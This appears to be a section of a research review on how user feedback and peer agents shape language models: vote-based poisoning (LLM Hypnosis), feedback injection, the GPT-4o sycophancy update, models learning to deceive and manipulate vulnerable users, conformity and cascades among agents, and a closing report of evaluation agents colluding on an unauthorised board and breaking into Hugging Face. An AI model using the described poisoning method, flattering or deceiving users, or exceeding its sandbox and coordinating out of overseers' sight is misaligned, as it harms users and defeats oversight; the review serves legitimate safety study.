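| Live teaching with TAMER or COACH | Users of the agent being taught | Within minutes for simple behaviours | Give the opposite feedback or restore an earlier version |
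| Training on one user's reactions | Users of those weights or that adapter | Overnight, or after some tens of interactions | Train on opposite reactions or restore an earlier version |
| Ratings that train a shared model | All users of that model | When the developer releases the new version | Retrain or restore an earlier version |

A bad rule in stored memory is easy to correct, but only if someone notices it. Restoring earlier weights is cruder because it also removes the good lessons learned since then. Opposite feedback worked for Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated user, but it requires the agent to keep producing something the user can correct. Kongsilp's collapsed shopping agents rarely completed a purchase, so they had few successes to learn from. One kept training on its old bad lessons and remained at 0 for 60 days.

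A developer can also train written lessons into a model's weights. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had models play two text games and write down what they learned. A model at first won more often with more notes in its context, but the gains levelled off as the notes filled the available space. The researchers then trained the model to answer without the notes as it would have answered with them, and it did better than it had with the notes. The feedback came from the games, but a company could do the same with notes from its users' conversations, and deleting a note after training would not undo its effect.

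## Feedback loops between an agent and its users

Users' reactions can change a shared model, and the model also affects its users, including how they react to its later answers. A few people can use this loop to mislead the model, and the model can also learn to give false or misleading answers that win users' approval.

### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can influence a shared model by voting on its answers, even though the attacker can't write the answers and casts only a tiny share of the votes. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up whenever the false one appears. Each vote creates a training example in which the model made the false claim and a user approved.

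The researchers tested this mainly on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used KTO to train it on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. In one test, the false claim was that the "wag", an animal the researchers had invented, lives in the jungles of Africa.

They first tested this training with an attacker who could write the training examples directly. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general ability, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed the attack's effect.

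With votes alone, the effect was smaller and depended on the type of question:

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure choice in multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% before, 51% after | Went back to what the model said before the attack |
| Invented animals, with the target question added to each request | 5% before, 65% after | Same |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | Same |
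| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% insecure |

General ability, as measured by TinyMMLU, again stayed about the same. Scores remained around 60% in the tests with invented animals and around 70% in the test with code, and rose by about 2 points in the test with false news.

The insecure code turned off the check of a website's security certificate, and models already know how to write such code. It seems easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to make it state a new "fact" unprompted. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, the model gave poisoned answers to only 16% of open-ended questions.

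The random choice is important because of how an upvote changes the model. Suppose the model makes the false statement with probability p. The attacker can reward it only when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. When it does appear, the gradient on the model's preference for the false statement over the true one is proportional to 1 − p, because a statement that is already almost certain can't become much more probable. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

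p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 if p is 0.01 or 0.99. A model asked a plain question about wags will almost never say that they exist, and if it has to say so, the vote can't make that answer any more likely. Asking the model to choose at random keeps p near the middle. In the researchers' tests, the false statement appeared in 43% of GPT-5's answers, 47% of those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 68% of Zephyr's.

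Ordinary feedback did not dilute the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happens because the poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other things and doesn't counteract them. If so, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

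These results don't show that one person could do the same to a commercial chatbot. The researchers built the training examples from prepared answers, and checked separately that models would give such answers. A company might discard suspicious votes, limit how many it uses from one account, or combine them with other signals. The researchers could not test such safeguards. The training method may also matter. With DPO, the reported figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, although the researchers describe the results as comparable.

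Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) examined existing defences for systems that write code and found them ineffective. One of the systems they attacked copied examples from earlier users' feedback into its prompts, so an attacker's instructions could reach other users without any weight update. Another kept training on feedback, and a few malicious examples gave it a backdoor. They also describe how an attacker can work out a system's filters by submitting different kinds of feedback and seeing which have an effect.

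Other defences target bad labels in preference data. *SAFER* (2025) describes several methods for filtering such data, but cites an attack that got past conventional defences by reversing only 0.3% of the labels. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), earlier methods for training on a fixed set of preferences handled random errors but not deliberate attacks. The paper proposes a version of DPO that tolerates a limited number of reversed labels. This method may not stop Hillel and colleagues' attacker, who also chooses the questions. Ignoring votes may not be enough either if the developer trains on users' follow-up messages, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, because an attacker can write those too.

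### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' votes can distort a model even when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

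OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much each change contributed.

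A new signal can do this even when the old one works properly. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes score them 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal and votes | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The main signal still prefers the frank answer by the same margin, but at equal weights, training favours the flattering one.

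Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results from users. Testing whether users like a model is a poor check on one that has learned to please them, because flattery can raise both the training reward and the test result.

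In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company later said that it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far such training could go. In each round, a model talked to simulated users, the users gave a thumbs up or down, and KTO updated the model. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Language models also played the users, in four settings:

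| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, avoid the subject or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
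| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments, all the simulated users could be won over in these ways, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting. The researchers therefore split the simulated therapy users into two groups. One was gullible or dependent on the chatbot and approved of harmful encouragement, while the other was independent and did not. Even when the susceptible group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

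The group's small size offers little protection. Suppose 2% of users approve only of harmful encouragement and the rest approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets approval from 98% of users, but a model that can tell the groups apart can get approval from all of them. Training for approval therefore rewards the model for finding the vulnerable 2%. The model could pick them out by other differences in what it knew about them, even without a description of them as gullible.

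Williams and colleagues point out that this targeting resembles a backdoor, except that nobody planted it. The trigger is a type of user. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, but it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by adding ordinary safety data to the training, but this had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. They also used GPT-4o mini to identify harmful conversations and keep them out of the training. They tried four versions of this filter, which used a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and training against the flagged conversations. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

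In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter accepted. A filter can therefore work well on individual conversations while the conversations it accepts, taken together, still train the model to behave harmfully.

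Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did little to reveal the harmful behaviour. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. The added safety data improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so it could make a developer more confident in a model that was still dangerous.

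The researchers also let some models write out their reasoning before answering. These models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer, but it suggests that a developer can't rely on a model to notice and correct what it has learned.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that the setting in which users try something harmful is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users rewarding harmful answers would be enough to create the risk. They also cite a study in which training on human raters' judgments made the models better at convincing people of wrong answers. OpenAI's experience supports the milder claim that votes can favour flattery, but it doesn't show that a commercial model has learned to single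 out vulnerable people.

### Preferences that the agent can change

Approval is an imperfect measure of what people want, and an agent can also change what they want. A person may then sincerely approve of an outcome they would once have rejected, so even a perfect measure of their preferences wouldn't be enough to tell whether the agent had served them well.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which the person's way of scoring outcomes can change over time, partly because of what the agent does. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob dislikes them, and scores each showing at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores each showing at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system makes three choices in a row:

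| Whose preferences count | Never show them | Always show them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −300 | Never |
| Bob's at each moment | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always |
| Bob's at the end | 0 | 300 | Always |

An instruction to satisfy Bob's preferences doesn't specify which row to use, and the system would still have to choose one even if it had complete information about Bob.

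Carroll and colleagues argue that this choice is implicit in existing training methods. Recommendation systems that maximize clicks over a long period resemble the second row, because each click is counted by what the person wants at that moment. Standard training on human ratings is closer to the third, because people rate an answer after it may have influenced them. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then trains on them for a long time uses the first row.

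The first row seems safest for Bob, but it would protect whatever views he started with. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him and would try to persuade him again if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Serving a person's initial preferences can also make them unhappy later. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

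Looking further ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. With only one choice, a system that counts Bob's preferences at each moment would not change him, because the first showing loses 100. With three or more choices, it would do better by changing him. Looking further ahead does help with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the service less tomorrow, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will use it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback describes a problem like clickbait. Training for long-term satisfaction might reduce flattery that users eventually tire of, but it could also reward changing the users so that they don't tire of it.

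The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. One of their own proposals lets the agent influence a person only if every version of that person would score the result at least as highly as if the agent had done nothing. This prevents the agent from converting Bob, but it also rules out much useful influence. A tutor or therapist may have to do things that the person initially dislikes, and the rule forbids those things if even one version of the person objects.

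A person's scores aren't enough to tell good influence from bad. The same scores could describe a reluctant patient who learned to enjoy exercise, and many people would then want the agent to persist. We also need a judgment, made independently of the scores, about which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues use simple invented cases and assume that the agent knows how preferences will change, so their examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having settled which changes are legitimate.

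### Opinions that circulate

An agent that talks to many people can also affect what they believe as a group. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn people's opinions, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. The paper argues that this could lead a population to settle on a false belief that new evidence can no longer change.

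In one mathematical model, each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with some error, and tells an AI system what they believe and how confident they are. The system combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person then treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count the same evidence again in every round.

Trust determines how much of the other side's stated confidence each side accepts. A trust of 0.1 means accepting a tenth of it. For each round trip between the system and its users, recycled confidence is multiplied by

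number of users × system's trust in each user × each user's trust in the system

With 100 users and trust of 0.05 on both sides, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. The recycled confidence fades, and the group eventually finds the right answer. With trust of 0.2, the product is 4, so the recycled confidence quadruples with each round trip. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon have almost no influence by comparison, so the errors in the early measurements become permanent. The threshold is a product of 1, which 100 users exceed when trust on both sides is above 0.1.

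The result depends heavily on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. If the system averaged the opinions of its 100 users, its trust in each would be 0.01, and the product would equal the users' trust in the system. Lock-in would then require users to trust the system more than their own beliefs. The proof also shows only that the group settles on a wrong value, which could be close to the right one.

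The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents and a central adviser, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. In each round, the adviser read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the agents updated theirs according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps and were almost unanimous after 200 rounds. But the agents had little else to learn from, whereas real people check facts and talk to one another, and models can learn from sources other than their users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues leave open how strongly these influences would counteract the loop.

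Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. After OpenAI released new GPT versions, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. The researchers consider this the first real-world evidence of such a loop. The drops fit their hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks, which could change the messages without changing anyone's beliefs. Variety also increased over time in some cases, possibly because people found more uses for the models.

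The mixed evidence on recommendation systems is another reason for caution. Some experiments and observational studies have found that these systems trap people in echo chambers, and others have found the opposite. Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews have not reached a firm conclusion. Recommendation systems usually adapt to each person, whereas most language models learn from all their users together and could narrow the views of the whole group. A model that adapted to one person would form a private loop with that person instead of a shared one. By the same formula, that loop locks in only if the two trust values multiply to more than 1, so at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself.

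## Conformity and shared conventions among language-model agents

Language models working on a task together often read one another's answers before giving their own. This can help a model notice its mistakes, but it can also lead to conformity, in which a model adopts its peers' answer in place of the one it would have given alone. Sycophancy is a similar tendency to agree with users.

### Measuring conformity

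Researchers first ask a model a question on its own. If it answers correctly, they ask again and tell it that its peers chose a particular wrong answer. Then

conformity rate = answers switched to the peers' wrong answer / questions answered correctly alone

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly alone and then changes 20 of those answers has a conformity rate of 25%. The design goes back to Solomon Asch, a psychologist who found in 1951 that people often abandon a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicts them.

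Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured this rate in 23 open models. They used three tests: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on a broad range of subjects; GPQA, which has hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which has short factual questions without answer options. The peers were scripted, and a unanimous group had four peers.

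| What the model reads about its peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most give the same wrong answer, one gives the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four give it and sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four give it with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

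More wrong peers meant more conformity. A short reason added a little, while a show of certainty made the peers less persuasive.

When all four peers agreed, models that changed their answer switched to the peers' option 84–89% of the time, so most of the changes came from the peers and not just from being asked twice. It matters which answer models switch to, because they can also change their answers when their peers don't favor any option. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small models changed 25% of their answers after receiving messages from six peers who all said they were unsure. One of the models, Mistral 7B, changed 44%.

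Models conformed most on hard questions. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between the models' average accuracy and their conformity was −0.92. Larger models did not conform less than smaller ones. Part of the effect comes from guessing, since a model that only guessed the correct answer has no grounds for keeping it when peers disagree. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. When four peers contradicted them, models still gave up 15% of these answers on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

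Models can hold an opinion when few of their peers disagree, then switch abruptly as more do. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found this pattern by telling models what share of their peers disagreed with them on topics such as green energy. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority did. Both models are now old, so the difference between them is more informative than either threshold.

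### Following for information or for acceptance

A model might follow its peers because their answers are evidence about the question, or because the situation resembles one in which people agree to be accepted. Psychologists call the first informational conformity and the second normative conformity. The two are hard to tell apart on questions with a correct answer, because a peer's answer is always some evidence of what is correct.

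Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a choice with no correct answer, such as whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference and said that other participants preferred the other fruit. The conformity rate here was the share of votes for the peers' choice. The researchers then changed one statement at a time:

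- To test for acceptance, they said that the ballot was either secret or public, with names. The peers' opinions were the same in both cases, so any extra conformity in the public vote should come from being seen.
- They strengthened the social pressure by saying that the vote would count in a performance review, or that the model would keep working with the same people.
- To test for information, they said that the peers had looked at the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

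Four of the six models conformed more in the public ballot than in the secret one, and five conformed more when the vote would count in a review. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Better-informed peers also increased conformity in five models. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes.

The experiment shows that models respond to social details that carry no information about the fruit. It doesn't show that they want to be accepted, since a model that had learned how people usually vote in such meetings would respond the same way. Bito and colleagues also compared activations in one model, Llama 3.1 70B, and found that the public ballot and the better-informed peers shifted its early-layer activations in different directions. But the two prompts contained different words, which would change those activations anyway.

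The same social cues could give one participant undue influence. When the prompt described earlier meetings in which others had backed a certain speaker, four models became more likely to follow that speaker. Three were also more likely to follow someone else whose shirt was the same colour as that speaker's.

### Who the peers are

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied the identity of the peers while keeping their answers the same. They gave 12 open models questions on nine tasks, along with a wrong answer that all seven peers agreed on. The average conformity rate was 13.3% when groups were not mentioned. They then told the model which group it belonged to and labelled each peer.

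| How the agents were divided | Wrong answer from the model's own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The division into blue and green produced the largest drop, even though it was arbitrary. Among the outside groups, only human peers had a rate (11.8%) that did not differ significantly from the rate without labels. The rise for peers from the same model family was not significant either.

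Every majority in the experiment was wrong, so a model did well if it ignored outside groups. Models that resist an outside group therefore aren't necessarily better at judging its answers. They might have ignored it just as often if it had been right.

In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the correct answer made people far less likely to conform. A lone correct peer also reduced conformity in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment. When Soffer and colleagues added a correct ally with a group label, the effect depended on the label. An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the model's own group gave the wrong answer, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. Soffer and colleagues also used larger groups than Hussain and Nielbo, which gave a single ally less weight.

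Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups.

### Whether peers mislead more than they correct

A model that never changed its answer could not be misled by its peers, but it would not learn from them either. Qu and colleagues measured how often models abandoned correct answers and how often they corrected wrong ones after seeing answers from six peers. In the baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer instead, the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%, an increase of 47.3 percentage points. When all six gave the correct answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%, an increase of only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues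 conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

Part of this gap comes from the baseline. The correct answer already had more support than any other in the mixed panel, so that panel was correcting some mistakes and protecting some right answers. Comparing the final rates gives a smaller difference, and Hussain and Nielbo's results go the other way:

| Test | Correct answers lost to unanimous wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by unanimous right peers |
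|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, seven datasets | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 71.0% | 94.3% |

The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so neither result should be treated as general. Qu and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and even these varied greatly. When the panel unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4%. When the panel unanimously gave the right answer, the two models corrected 98.2% and 5.0% of their wrong answers, respectively.

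Whether talking to peers helps overall also depends on how often the peers are right when the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly alone, and its peers all agree on a wrong answer for 75 of those. At the MMLU rates, it loses about 17 correct answers. If the peers all answer correctly on 125 of the 250 questions it got wrong, it gains about 75. But if they miss most of the same questions and all answer correctly on only 25, it gains about 15 and ends up slightly worse off. Copies of the same model are likely to fall into the second case.

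With the mixed panel, giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised the share of correct answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6%. Qu and colleagues also found that as the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models moved towards those peers' answer more often, by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so adding titled peers also turned them from a minority into a majority, and the increase can't be attributed to the titles alone.

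### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions that ask for an immediate answer, including one that tells the model to reflect and one that gives it a more independent persona. The instruction to reflect helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers when peers were wrong, but they accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when peers were right. The other instructions had similar tradeoffs. One that the researchers wrote themselves, which told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, did no better. The model can't distinguish confident peers who are wrong from those who are right, so an instruction to stand firm makes it resist both.

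Asking models to reason step by step helped on MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics. On those subjects, models kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On subjects that depend on recall, reasoning changed little. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing a pattern in the results, though a rater who didn't know the study divided them almost identically.

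Hussain and Nielbo recommend letting an agent work out its answer before it sees its peers' answers. They didn't test this order, and Qu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Qu and colleagues had models reason both before and after seeing their peers' answers, and kept the earlier reasoning in the context. This cut the share of correct answers that models abandoned when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one from 63.9% to 36.5%. But the models also corrected fewer of their own mistakes, perhaps because a model that has written out a wrong argument tends to keep following it.

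Another idea is to let a model change its answer only when its confidence in the original is low. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) shows that such a filter is limited because a change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. The filter can therefore identify harmful changes only as well as it can tell whether the original answer was right. Hu tested signals such as stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and test. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of harmful changes only by blocking most of the helpful ones too. The same limit would apply to any better signals that may exist.

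An agent can also use information from outside the current exchange, such as its peers' past accuracy. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first gave small models five rounds of their peers' earlier answers and trained them with a reward for correct final answers. The models learned to rely on their peers but mostly ignored the track records. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles, so that the peer with the good record was wrong, one model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. When both peers were wrong, it fell to 48.7%.

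Their remedy splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only the peers' track records and names the most reliable peer, and training rewards it for choosing correctly. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers, and its own summary of the peers. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B scored 55.0% alone, 42.5% with ordinary training on peers' answers, and 70.0% with the two-step method. The test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 points. Some other models gained nothing, and the researchers made sure that one peer was always strong.

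Trusting a peer for its good record becomes a weakness if that peer changes. With the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40% when the researchers swapped the peers' roles. Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by taking over an agent that others have learned to trust.

### Groups that settle on a mistake

When every agent reads the others' answers and revises its own, a mistake can spread through the whole group. In Hu's simulations, groups in which most agents started with the right answer nearly always ended with it, while groups in which most started wrong usually settled on a confident wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the final consensus was correct in 71–100% of cases when most agents started right and in 0–32% when most started wrong.

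These groups mostly started wrong on hard questions, so a simple vote without discussion would also have failed. Shared training therefore explains why so many agents began with the same mistake. Discussion then removed the correct minority, which was outvoted in 71–100% of the cases where one existed. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents didn't help. Groups that mixed different models scored 60–66%, below their best member's 71–77%. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a divided one, so it did help to avoid showing a model unanimous peers.

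### Cascades

Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages if each sees how popular an option already is. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. In some of Music Lab's separate online markets, people could see how often others had downloaded each song.

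In the new version, each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The researchers ran 13 models and gave the agents different personas. For each model they created 17 separate worlds:

- In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the songs in random order.
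- In another eight worlds of 720 agents, the songs were also sorted by popularity.

The parallel worlds help separate influence from shared tastes. All the agents in a world ran on the same model, so they might agree without influencing one another. When agents couldn't see the counts, two random groups of 720 gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. When they could see the counts, different songs became popular in different worlds. Shared tastes can't explain that difference, because the agents and songs came from the same source.

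Early choices had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, in the worlds sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among independent agents did. The researchers also measured how far the recommendations moved from those of the independent agents, using the same kind of sum as the soft-label loss in distillation. On average, the models moved about nine times as far as people had in Music Lab when only the counts were shown, and about four times as far when the songs were also sorted.

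In Music Lab, people partly corrected these distortions. In 15 of 16 worlds, their choices in the second half were closer than those in the first half to what independent people preferred. The models' choices moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and in the sorted worlds the average change was about zero. The models might still have corrected the distortions over a longer run.

More capable models followed the crowd less. GPT-5 moved about as far from its independent choices as people did in the sorted worlds, while Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one, but not necessarily on harder tasks or when agents can put pressure on each other. The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to songs and chose how many to try, whereas the models read lyrics and always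 tried four. Testing people on the models' task would show how much of the gap comes from these differences.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents can also develop a convention without seeing what the population as a whole is doing. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents repeatedly met in pairs and tried to choose the same name, and whole populations came to use one name. The populations also favoured certain names even when individual agents showed no preference, and a committed minority could replace an established name with another.

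A simple model shows how a population can have a bias that no agent shows alone. Suppose there are two names, Q and M, and an agent with no experience picks either with equal probability. Later, each agent remembers its last two partners. If both used the same name, it uses that name. If they used different names, it picks Q 55% of the time. When a fraction a of the agents uses Q, the expected fraction in the next round is

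a² + 2a(1 − a) × 0.55 = a + 0.1 × a(1 − a)

This is always more than *a*, unless everyone already uses the same name. In a large population, the use of Q grows from 50% to about 95% in some 30 rounds. Testing agents one at a time before they had met anyone would reveal no preference, because the slight preference for Q appears only when an agent has mixed experience. The result therefore depends on both a shared disposition and the agents' influence on each other.

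A similar calculation shows why a minority can suddenly change a group's convention. Suppose everyone uses the name Q, and then some agents switch permanently to M. The others use whichever name at least three of their last five partners used.

| Share committed to M | Chance that at least three of five partners use M at first | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Use of M stalls at about 11% |
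| 20% | 5.8% | Use of M rises to 25%, 28%, 31% and eventually 100% |

With 20%, each convert makes further converts more likely. The tipping point in this example is about 17%, but it depends entirely on how agents respond to what they have seen. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's two models needed very different amounts of disagreement before they changed their opinions, so we have no reason to expect all language models to share one tipping point.

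### Cooperation across generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether a group's habits could improve from one generation to the next. Their agents played a donor game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver gives up. New agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the most successful earlier agents. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Reading successful strategies therefore didn't lead every model to the same level of cooperation.

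Tewolde and colleagues later tested contracts and mediators. More successful models became more common in these tests, but no agent read what an earlier one had written. The tests showed that the rules of the game also affect cooperation, but they did not show whether written strategies can pass cooperation on to later agents.

### When the influence lasts

In the conformity experiments, the peers' answers appeared only in the model's context, so their influence ended with the conversation. It could have lasted only if the answers or their effects had been saved in a memory, a shared record or training data.

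A shared record can preserve a convention even when no agent remembers anything. In Hashemi and colleagues' study, each agent acted once, but its recommendations stayed in the counts and influenced hundreds of later agents. The written strategies in Vallinder and Hughes' study worked in a similar way. Agents with persistent notes can also pass on lessons. Mistral, for example, did better with rules that Claude had written, but a false rule could spread in the same way.

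Agents influence a model's weights when a developer trains the model on what they wrote. This training could pass on a group's wrong answer and, through subliminal learning, traits that don't appear in the text. Zhou and colleagues changed a model's weights more deliberately, by training it to decide which peers to trust.

### Evidence outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the following month and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them.

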